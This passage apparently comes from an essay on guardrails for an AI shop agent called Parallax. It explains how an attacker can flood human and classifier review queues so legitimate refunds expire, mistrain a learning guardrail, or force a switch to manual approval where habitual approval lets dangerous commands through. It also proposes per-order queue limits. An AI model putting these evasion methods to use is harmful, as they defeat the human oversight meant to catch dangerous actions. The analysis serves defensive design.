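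The shop faces the same problem among its own customers, because an attacker's tickets and an honest customer's tickets belong to the same tenant. The shop could limit the evaluator time each account may use, but an attacker can open new accounts for free. A limit for each paid order is harder to get around, because the attacker has to buy something to get each extra share of the evaluator's time. Questions from people who haven't bought anything would need a separate, smaller share.

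### People as the fallback

A person can judge an ambiguous refund that a fixed rule would have to allow or deny, but a person can handle fewer requests than any of the evaluators. Suppose the supervisor needs 2 minutes for each held refund, and each request expires after 5 minutes, which is Parallax's default. An attacker sends 20 refund requests at once, and the coat customer's request arrives just after them. The supervisor decides two requests before the others expire, and the coat customer's request is denied without review. With a longer deadline, the supervisor would reach her request after 40 minutes, if no more arrived in the meantime.

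Fokou limits how often Parallax can ask for approval, because a flood of requests could lead people to approve by reflex. However, an attacker's requests can still displace legitimate ones under this limit. He also considers letting the guardrail learn which actions a user always approves, but warns that an attacker could mistrain it with a series of harmless-looking requests. Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of held calls rises, since too many holds can lead people to approve calls without properly checking them.

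The same may be happening with coding agents. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that manual review can become a habit, although most of those prompts were probably for safe commands. If an attacker could force a switch from the classifier to manual approval, a user who approves out of habit could let a dangerous command run, even though the system would appear to have failed closed because nothing runs without a person's consent.

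The shop can make better use of its supervisor by allowing each order only one place in the queue. In the example, the attacker would then have to make 20 separate purchases to keep the coat customer waiting.
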